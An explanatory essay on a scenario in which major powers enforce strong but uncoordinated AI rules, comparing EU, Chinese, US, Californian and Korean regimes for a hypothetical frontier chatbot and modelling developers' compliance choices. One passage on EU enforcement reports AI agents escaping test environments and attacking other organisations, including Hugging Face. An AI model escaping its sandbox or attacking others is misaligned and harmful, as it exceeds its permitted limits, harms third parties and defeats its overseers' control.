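# Strong national AI rules without international coordination

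## What a fragmented world of strong AI rules is

A *fragmented strong-rules world* is a possible future in which the major powers all enforce demanding rules on artificial intelligence, the rules differ, and no treaty or other binding agreement links them. It would extend the current pattern in AI governance, meaning the laws, agencies, standards and agreements through which public authorities try to control how companies build and use AI. Almost all of the parts that carry penalties are national or, in the European Union's case, regional. The EU has its AI Act, China has strict controls on training data and on foreign AI systems, and many smaller countries have written their own rules. A series of international summits between governments has mostly produced declarations and voluntary promises.

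### Regimes, strength and coordination

A *regime* is the AI rules of one jurisdiction together with the bodies that enforce them. The definition includes those bodies because a legal text has little effect by itself. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a method for scoring countries and treats national governance as a portfolio of instruments. A statute can create a duty but leave later rules to specify how it works. A strategy can provide money without giving an injured person any right to enforce. Voluntary guidance may describe good practice in more detail than any statute, but a company can ignore it without penalty. Whether any of these instruments is put into practice depends on budgets and mandates.

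A national AI regime is also easy to overlook when the country has no general AI law, because the working rules are in financial supervision, court administration, online safety law and public procurement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that a quarter of the instruments in its sample govern a single sector.

*Governance strength* means how demanding a jurisdiction's AI rules are and how reliably its authorities enforce them at home. A demanding rule that nobody enforces is weak, and so is a trivial rule that everybody obeys. Strength describes a single jurisdiction, so a country could score at the top of the range without coordinating with any other.

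*International coordination* covers the arrangements by which states align their rules, share information or practise *mutual recognition*, in which one regime accepts another's tests or approvals as its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can require long negotiations between governments with different values. A lack of coordination therefore doesn't necessarily mean that diplomacy failed, because some governments may have decided that these drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

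A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, told experts answering its 2026 survey *AI and the Next Global Order* to think of frontier capabilities as "a moving target, not today's benchmark". Differences between regimes matter most for frontier models, because a handful of companies build them and sell the same model in dozens of countries, where it can fall under many regimes at once.

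### What a scenario is for

A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for a planner to ask how a policy would fare in it, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an event and proves more or less accurate. The UK government's *Futures Toolkit*, a handbook for officials, warns that no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British policymakers, leaves their likelihood out of scope. Planners can do useful work without such estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Scenarios suit AI because forecasts about it have a poor record. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies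 scenario planning to AI risk, adds that scenarios can show which questions are worth forecasting.

Planners often build scenarios from *scenario axes*, each a line between two extreme outcomes of one uncertain factor. The UK government's toolkit advises officials to pick factors that are both important and highly uncertain, and to describe the two extremes for each, which need not be good or bad. It then advises them to choose two independent axes and cross them to make a grid of four possible worlds.

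AI scenarios have been built on different axes. The OECD (2024), a group of mostly rich democracies, crossed safety and responsibility with inclusion and access. CFR crossed the concentration of frontier capability with the coherence of international governance. The UK Government Office for Science used six uncertainties, including global cooperation, each on a five-point scale. None of these sets has an axis for how strong national rules are. The UK set has a good reason for this, because its scenarios leave out UK policy so that officials can test policies against them. But locating a fragmented world of strong rules requires a separate axis for the strength of national rules.

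| | Coordination absent | Coordination present |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak national rules** | Governments demand little and agree on little. Developers set most of their own limits. | Governments meet, sign declarations and share information, but few companies face an enforceable duty. |
| **Strong national rules** | The fragmented strong-rules world: each major power enforces demanding rules of its own design. | States enforce demanding rules that they have aligned, or accept each other's tests. |

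The strength of national AI rules and the degree of international coordination are mostly independent. A parliament can pass and enforce a strict law without consulting anyone abroad, and governments can hold summits for years without legislating. The exception is mutual recognition of test results, which is of little use unless both sides run good tests.

The axes also interact, so we draw a grid instead of scoring each one separately. Convergence Analysis makes the general point that a planner's preference on one parameter can flip depending on the value of the other. Here, a lack of coordination puts almost no burden on a developer while national rules are weak, because there is little to reconcile, but once the rules are strong, every difference between them adds to the burden.

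*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of respondents to the CFR survey put the coherence of AI governance in 2035 in the lower half of a hundred-point scale, with a mean of 32. CFR collected 362 responses between April and June 2026 from foreign-policy people, most of them in North America, whom it reached through its own membership and partner institutes. The result is strong support for the left-hand column, at least among this group, but it answers only half the question of how plausible the lower left box is.

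CFR described the fragmented end of its scale as each major country operating "its own competing framework", which could be strict or weak. Only 5 percent of respondents believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, which is the nearest thing to evidence on strength and suggests weak rules.

### Three conditions

A world belongs in the lower left box if its major powers enforce their AI rules at home, the rules differ in content, and no binding arrangement joins them.

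The enforcement condition excludes regimes that exist only on paper: strategies, guidance, statutes still waiting for their implementing rules, and companies' promises to governments. It also excludes a world in which one power regulates strictly and the others barely regulate. That world is also fragmented, but it is divided between rules and no rules. The present world only partly meets the condition. The Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that US policy had shifted from safety towards a "growth-first" and unregulated approach.

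The rules differ in content when a developer that satisfies one regime does not automatically satisfy the others. This excludes a world in which countries have copied one another's laws, even without any agreement to do so. Rules that cover the same topics can still differ in content. The twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* nearly all address the same four functions, in similar terms, and draw on the same few international reference points. They differ in almost everything else, including legal force and how a law decides which models it covers. A provider that sells in all of these markets has to check in each one whether its model is covered.

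The mapping shows "different governance shapes, not a ranking from weak to strong". The split between EU, US and Chinese rules already raises compliance costs, creates uncertainty about liability and adds pressure to keep data inside national borders, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026).

The last condition, that no binding arrangement joins the regimes, excludes treaties, mutual recognition agreements and joint rulemaking that states must follow, but it allows a good deal of diplomacy. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 drew attention to the risks of frontier systems, and the Seoul process that followed added voluntary company commitments and cooperation between public institutions. Both can exist in a fragmented world of strong rules because neither obliges a state to change its rules. At the 2025 summit in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom did not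 sign even the declaration. CFR's survey offers a fair test of what would count as binding: a treaty with legal obligations on frontier AI and some verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, similar to international nuclear safeguards. Chatham House, the London policy institute, sees structural barriers to any such system.

This condition can be partly met. If the EU and the United States accepted each other's model tests and China stayed outside the arrangement, the condition would fail between the EU and the United States but still hold between each of them and China. A partial arrangement is easier to imagine than a global one, so the real world may fit this scenario for some pairs of countries and not for others.

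### Four global outcomes

Worlds that meet the three conditions can still be quite different. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats AI law as a contest in which governments and companies respond to each other's moves, and describes four ways the contest could settle. The result depends on how far governments' preferences diverge and how much companies lose when they cannot sell one product everywhere. Companies have to work out what each country requires, and adapting the product forfeits the savings from making a single version. If they end up with regional versions, users may also lose the benefit of sharing one network. The paper groups these losses together as lost economies of scale and assumes that they make products worse, more expensive or both.

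In the outcome called multiple local regimes, each country regulates its own market and tolerates some evasion, because pursuing it abroad would invite retaliation. Adapting products to each market is cheap enough that companies do it. Consumer protection works roughly this way. European and American rules differ, and many of the same goods are sold in both places with different warranties and disclosures.

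Governments harmonise their rules when they find the differences too costly. In merger control, for example, many countries adopted competition laws after the fall of the Soviet Union, and conflicts over international mergers became expensive. The United States and others then backed bodies such as the International Competition Network to bring national practices closer together.

Companies can also harmonise rules themselves. Under the *Brussels effect*, firms adopt EU rules worldwide because one product version is cheaper than several. After the EU required USB-C connectors within the bloc, Apple adopted them for all iPhones worldwide from the iPhone 15 onwards. It could do this because no other government insisted on the old connector.

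The remaining outcome is full separation, also called fragmentation or the "Splinternet". Governments insist on their own rules even if that means losing scale, and companies build separate products or leave the market. Google and Meta left China over requirements they did not want to meet.

Harmonised regimes are not fragmented in this sense. If governments harmonise by treaty or mutual recognition, a binding arrangement joins their regimes, and if they simply converge on the same rules, the content no longer differs. The Brussels effect also removes the differences in content, in practice if not on paper. Other countries may keep their own laws, but a developer that follows the EU's stricter ones has already met them.

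Multiple local regimes and full separation both pass all three tests. In each, governments enforce their own rules, the rules differ, and nothing binding connects them. But governments under multiple local regimes tolerate some evasion, and if they tolerated a great deal, the arrangement would fail the enforcement test.

Under multiple local regimes, a developer can handle a gap between two countries' rules with some legal work and a few changes to the product. Under full separation, it must build a second product or give up one of the markets. Lancieri and colleagues judge that local regimes let each country have the rules it prefers without much loss of scale. They think separation can still be worthwhile, but only if a country gains more from its own law than its people lose through higher prices and lower quality.

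Countries with different AI rules could be benign neighbours or separate islands, and which one probably varies from rule to rule. According to the paper, people who use AI systems depend less on one another than people who use social media, so national versions do less harm. But building the models takes enormous scale. A rule that requires a label on AI-generated text affects only the product around the model, so a developer can comply country by country. A rule about which data may go into training affects the model itself, and two incompatible rules could mean two training runs. The same two countries might then be benign neighbours on labelling and separate islands on training data.

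In their summary of the article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect governments to insist on independence where it matters most to them, such as in computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively where it benefits them. They expect neither global harmonisation nor a worldwide spread of EU rules in the short to medium term. They stress that the four outcomes are stylised and that many real regimes will combine them.

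Strict national rules without coordination have three consequences for frontier models, whether the differences between the rules are easy to manage or ruinous. The first is *regulatory arbitrage*, in which a developer chooses where or how to build or release a product so that lighter rules apply. The second is a *conflict of obligations*, in which obeying one jurisdiction's rule means breaking another's. The third concerns *coverage*, the share of a given risk that at least one enforced rule reaches. Several strict regimes can overlap heavily on some risks and all miss others.

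## How the EU, Chinese and US rules treat the same model

Suppose a company in California trains a chatbot using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and offers it in every country that allows it. The company earns $20 billion a year and has no offices abroad. For each market, its lawyers need to know what brings the chatbot under the local rules, what the company must then do, which authority receives the information and what the penalty is for refusing. The answers would be very different in the EU, China, California and South Korea, and the US federal government would mostly make requests rather than impose requirements.

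### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers the chatbot because the company offers it in the EU, regardless of where the company is based. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the enforcement powers apply to any company with a general-purpose model on the EU market. Lawyers call this *extraterritorial reach*, a law's application to firms or conduct outside the state that made it. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact.

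Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most capable general-purpose models and could do large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. It identifies these models with a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which the extra duties apply. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers do in training. The chatbot's training used thirty times that amount.

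A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to have dangerous capabilities. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it may argue that its model lacks those capabilities despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. It must update the threshold when necessary, because better algorithms can reach the same capability with fewer operations.

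Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Systemic risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The provider must also secure the model and the hardware, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

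The Act also has separate rules for the chatbot as a product. Since 2 August 2026 it has had to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and its output has to carry marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Because our company supplies both the chatbot and its underlying model, the AI Office enforces these rules too. If another firm had built the chatbot on the same model, a national authority would usually enforce them.

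The Act also bans some practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine, and the newest ban, which took effect this month, covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

The Act's longest set of duties, which covers "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, doesn't apply yet. It would matter to our company if, for example, a bank wanted the chatbot to help decide who gets a loan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* explains that the technical standards companies would need to comply were running late.

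#### From information requests to fines

The duties on general-purpose models date from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has a ladder of powers:

- **Documents.** Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk.
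- **Measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For our company, 3 percent is $600 million. The €15 million alternative only matters to firms with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer to an information request or refusing access to the model, even if the model itself breaks no rule. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

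Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes a structured dialogue that usually comes before any order, in which a provider can offer commitments that the European Commission then makes binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some later accounts, such as Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), give 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda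 sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission left out some providers with which it was already in close contact, Euractiv reports, so a company's absence from the first round of requests doesn't mean the Commission had no questions for it.

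Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of a test environment and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October, the European Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

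In September, a Commission spokesman said of the AI Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and raised the possibility of recalling models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which could open that month or slip to January. But its spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so four months into enforcement its formal action against them was still at the lowest step. A case would also have to overcome the Act's research exemption, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

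The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Sixty outside scientists advise the Office, but they can't replace staff who review documents and run tests full time.

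Staffing matters because much of the regime depends on what companies report about themselves. Each company counts its own training operations, runs its own evaluations and decides when an incident is serious. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, criticised this reliance on self-reporting and called for the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results.

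### China

China's main rules have no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which seven government departments issued in 2023, apply when a company offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether training took 10^23 operations or 10^26. They don't cover a company that builds a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

A service that could shape public opinion, as a general chatbot plainly could, needs a security assessment and a registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The registration is called *bei'an*, or "filing", but in practice it works as a licence, because the service can't lawfully open until the regulator accepts it.

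China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a 2024 technical document, which it later turned into a national standard. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, draws 1,000 of them at random and must get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. The model also must not be too cautious, so it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system.

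Much of China's regulation concerns what the chatbot says. The 2023 measures require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how workers labelled it.

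China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry both a mark that users can see or hear and a mark in the file's metadata that lets platforms trace it. The EU's transparency rules have a similar purpose, but a company still has to check each jurisdiction's format separately.

If the chatbot imitates a person, the July 2026 rules on human-like AI services also apply. The University of Turku's account covers the December 2025 draft, which had strict requirements on emotional manipulation, the protection of minors and separate consent before a company uses people's conversations. Under an April 2026 ethics guideline, AI organisations are to set up internal review committees, and some high-risk work, including systems that can influence public opinion, goes to experts organised by government departments.

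China's September 2026 safety framework looks like the latest in a series whose 2024 and 2025 editions came from the same standards committee and were voluntary guidance. Those editions covered frontier risks such as loss of control, but such a document gets legal force only if a regulator writes parts of it into a binding rule or into the assessment that services must pass. So China's binding rules mostly concern content and data, while its treatment of extreme risks is mostly advisory.

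The 2023 measures let regulators issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, but some penalties are in other statutes. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. For a foreign company, the fine is minor compared with being blocked. The CAC can arrange for network operators to block a foreign service that breaks the rules, and our company would then lose the whole Chinese market.

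Chinese authorities do use these powers. The CAC had registered more than 300 generative AI services by spring 2025. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse that year, it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. Local regulators have acted against services that failed to register, according to the University of Turku. In February 2026, the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition, including action against people who had set up fake websites in the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during 2026 and that labelling was a main driver. These cases mostly concern content, paperwork and fraud, so they are poor evidence of how the state would handle a dangerous frontier model.

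### The United States

The United States, the chatbot's home country, has no general federal AI law. Export controls can stop a developer from supplying a model abroad, but no federal statute requires a company to assess the risks of its model before releasing it to Americans. Executive Order 14409 relies on a voluntary framework that may give the government useful information, but developers can legally decline to take part.

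The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop models. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has been reluctant to act. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

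So the binding rules for our company come from California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million. Our company meets both thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

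California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own use of its models, and report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

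SB 53 lets the company decide most of what goes in its framework. A company that publishes weak commitments and keeps them may well comply. It breaks the law if it publishes nothing, misleads the public about the risks or breaks its own commitments. The state's Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of our company's annual revenue.

Mills reports that in September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million, well below the EU's maximum for this company. If passed, the bill would move the federal government from voluntary arrangements to serious penalties.

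### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines features of the other regimes. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and our company is large enough that it must appoint a local representative.

The chatbot's provider must tell Korean users that they are using generative AI and label its output. The law's implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, alongside other criteria. Developers of models above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

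This resembles the EU's law on a smaller scale, except for the penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to notify users, appoint a representative or obey an order from the ministry. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would therefore normally be ordered to comply before it could be fined. The government also said it would hold off on fines for at least a year, so before 2027 a foreign developer that breaks the law mainly risks embarrassment and a difficult relationship with the ministry.

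### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What triggers the rules | Main duties | Who receives the information | Maximum penalty | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; above the threshold, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | AI Office; business customers; the public | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model | Information requests since 24 August; no fines |
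| **China** | Offering generative AI to the public | Security assessment, registration, content control, labels | CAC and its local offices | Suspension or blocking; fines up to 10 million yuan | Routine registration; many actions over content and unregistered services |
| **US, federal** | The developer's choice to take part | Voluntary framework | Federal government | None for declining | Not applicable |
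| **California** | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force for less than a year |
| **South Korea** | Effect on Korean users; safety duties from 10^26 operations | User notice, labels, risk assessment, local representative | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | Grace period on fines |

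### Whether the three powers regulate the same thing

The EU, Chinese and US rules all use the terms safety, risk and transparency. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that, despite these shared terms, the three governments regulate different things.

They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and turned each jurisdiction's texts into a network of words. A program moved a window of fifteen words along the text and recorded which words turned up together. It kept a link between two words mainly if they shared a window more often than chance would predict. The measure was normalised pointwise mutual information:

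NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words are independent and 1 if they only ever appear together.

Guo and Zhang then looked for the most central words, taking those with many links as a sign of what the texts treat as the problem. To find the means of carrying out the policy, they used eigenvector centrality, which scores a word higher if its neighbours are also well connected.

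The three networks differed much as predicted. In the EU texts, the most connected term was "high risk", and the terms for regulatory mechanisms concerned certification, such as "conformity assessment" (0.455) and "notified body" (0.451), an independent organisation that checks products. The nearest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the US texts, the central term was "risk", the mechanisms were spread over sectors such as education and finance, and the nearest neighbour of "safety" was "robustness" (0.383). In the Chinese texts, the central term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The mechanisms concerned generated content and labels, and the nearest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242).

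According to the paper, the EU treats a model as a product that needs a certificate, the US treats it as an engineering system that should work reliably, and China treats it as a service that must not disturb social order. The paper calls this "structural incommensurability". If it is right, governments could want to coordinate and still fail, because a certificate from one regime would show compliance with requirements that another regime doesn't have.

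The American result looks fragile. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once in the texts falls inside fifteen windows. In the paper's US data, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall inside exactly fifteen, so each apparently occurs only once. The finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may therefore depend on a single passage. The European finding is much better supported, since "health" falls inside 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". President Trump also revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so part of the US material describes a policy that no longer exists. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and that their material covers only a short period.

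The result is harder still to apply to frontier models, because the EU's certificates and notified bodies belong to its high-risk rules, most of which won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Our chatbot is currently covered by the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which overlap considerably with those in California and South Korea. All three single out models by their training compute and require developers to assess severe risks and have a way of dealing with incidents. Their thresholds, paperwork and penalties differ, but these are ordinary differences that negotiators can work on.

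China's binding rules cover what a public AI service says, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. An EU evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a weapon would do little to help a chatbot pass the test questions required by the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the EU's AI Office would learn almost nothing about loss of control from a pass. China's rules seem to differ from the others in what they regulate, while the EU's and California's seem to differ more in degree.

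### How much of this the authorities enforce

China has the strongest record. Developers must register before release, so the regulator doesn't have to find violators afterwards, and a developer without approval cannot lawfully offer a public service. But this strength is mostly in content, data and labelling. China's published framework for the catastrophic risks that worry European and Californian legislators is demanding in places but, judging by its earlier editions, voluntary.

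The EU's law on frontier models is the most demanding of the five on paper, with the largest fines and the power to remove a model from the market. Enforcement has started, and companies are answering formal questions under threat of a penalty. But the Commission has neither fined a provider nor forced a model off the market, and 36 evaluators would struggle to check several frontier developers at once. Progress is slower still in the member states, which have to enforce much of the rest of the Act. Only eight of the 27 had told the Commission their single point of contact by March 2026, months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

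California's rules are binding, but the penalties for breaking them are small, at least for a company of this size. The rules work largely through publicity, which may influence companies somewhat. Anthropic, for one, published a compliance framework before the law took effect. South Korea's law imposes real duties but, for now, almost no sanctions, so it is strong mainly on paper. US federal regulation is weak because the government has chosen not to impose a general regime.

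In the scenario, each major power enforces demanding rules. In late 2026, China does so for content, the EU is beginning to do so for frontier safety, and the US leaves the job to a state government. The Commission's planned investigations are the nearest test of whether the EU's column in the table will change. If the AI Office opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic and orders a change to how either company tests its models, the EU will have enforced frontier rules against a foreign developer. If it only sends another round of questions, the $600 million figure will remain theoretical.

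## How developers respond to differing rules

A developer facing a costly rule in one country can comply, look for a way around it, or leave that market. Lancieri and colleagues model this choice as a game in which governments respond to what companies do. They start with one country and then extend the game to several.

### The moves of the game

The government moves first by deciding whether a technology harms its citizens enough to justify a rule. If so, it usually regulates only conduct on its own territory, where its police, inspectors and courts already operate and violations are easier to find and punish than abroad.

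The company then decides whether to comply or evade. Lancieri and colleagues use "evade" to mean that a company moves an activity to a country with lighter rules but still hopes to serve customers in the country it left. This is harder for a carmaker, whose cars customs officers can stop at the port, than for a software company, which can copy its product at almost no cost and reach its users from anywhere. Online casinos, for example, have long sold bets to people in countries that forbid such bets.

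Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying as fair use. People in the EU could use the finished service, but Google avoided liability there because copyright law applies territory by territory and the copying had happened outside the EU. An AI developer that trains a model on copyrighted books in Texas and sells it in Paris could make much the same argument.

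The government can tolerate the evasion, if stopping it isn't worth the effort, or it can extend the law's reach. Competition authorities once policed only agreements made on their own territory, but to deal with international cartels they began pursuing any agreement that raised prices at home, wherever it was made. The US Congress also extended the reach of its law in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act requires American companies to hand over data covered by a warrant, even if they store it abroad.

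The company makes the last decision. If moving abroad no longer helps it avoid a country's rule, it can comply or leave that market. The country therefore ends up with no rule, products that comply, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or fewer products. Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is relatively rare, even among digital firms, partly because companies can anticipate the government's next move.

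The EU designed its AI Act to apply outside its borders from the start, so a Californian developer gains little from having no European office. Lancieri and colleagues see this partly as an attempt to remove opportunities for arbitrage and partly as a bid to lead the rest of the world. Copyright may still be a gap, because the Act requires a copyright policy but it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

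### Why closing a loophole creates conflict

Governments rarely extend a law's reach, even though doing so can work well, because they have to consider how other governments will respond.

Companies can reward a country for having light rules by bringing it jobs and exports. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, which gave it a reason to keep both, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered their own incentives. This competition makes arbitrage more attractive and gives stricter governments more reason to extend their laws.

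When a country extends its rules to any model sold to its citizens, developers can't escape those rules by moving. Suppose five countries regulate how developers train models. If each regulates only training on its own soil, a developer that trains in one of them follows one set of rules, and it will probably choose the country with the lightest. If all five regulate any model sold to their citizens, a developer that sells in all five must follow five sets of rules wherever it trains. It can manage that if the rules merely differ, but not if they contradict one another.

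The central trade-off is between leaving gaps that allow regulatory arbitrage and closing them by extending national laws abroad, which creates overlapping and sometimes conflicting laws. This trade-off is harsher under strong, uncoordinated national rules than it is today. Companies gain more from escaping demanding rules, so governments have more reason to pursue them abroad. Coordination would ease the problem, because a government that trusted a neighbour's enforcement would have less need to extend its own.

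### When compliance pays

The choice between complying and evading can be put into numbers. As an illustration, suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models would cost it €50 million, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million.

Write C for the cost of complying, F for the fine and p for the probability that the regulator catches the company and fines it. Complying costs C for certain, while evading costs pF on average. A company that cares only about expected cost complies if

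p > C / F = 50 / 600 ≈ 8.3%

Now suppose that the Commission would also remove the model from the market, and that the company would lose €1 billion of EU profit. Calling that loss L, the company complies if

p > C / (F + L) = 50 / 1,600 ≈ 3.1%

Regulators don't usually impose the largest fine available, so it helps to see what happens with a smaller one.

| What happens to a company that is caught | Total loss | The company complies if p is above |
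|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €600 million | 8.3% |
| Maximum fine and removal from the market | €1.6 billion | 3.1% |
| A tenth of the maximum fine | €60 million | 83% |
| A tenth of the maximum fine and removal | €1.06 billion | 4.7% |

With a modest fine and no removal from the market, the company would comply only if it were nearly sure of being caught. If it also faced removal, a chance of less than 5 percent could be enough to make it comply, even with a small fine, so most of the deterrence comes from the risk of losing the market.

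The calculation assumes that the regulator punishes a company as soon as the company is caught. But the Commission usually starts with a dialogue, and if the only consequence of being caught were having to comply later, evading would cost pC on average, which is never more than C. A purely calculating company would then put off complying until the Commission contacted it. However, the example leaves out lawsuits and business customers who won't buy from a company under investigation, both of which make evasion more expensive.

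The assumed compliance cost may also be too high. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or as much as 17 percent of development costs, for bringing an AI system or model into line with the AI Act. A frontier developer surely pays more, because it has to run difficult evaluations and secure its model. But if it paid €5 million, the first threshold would be 0.8 percent, and evasion would make little financial sense.

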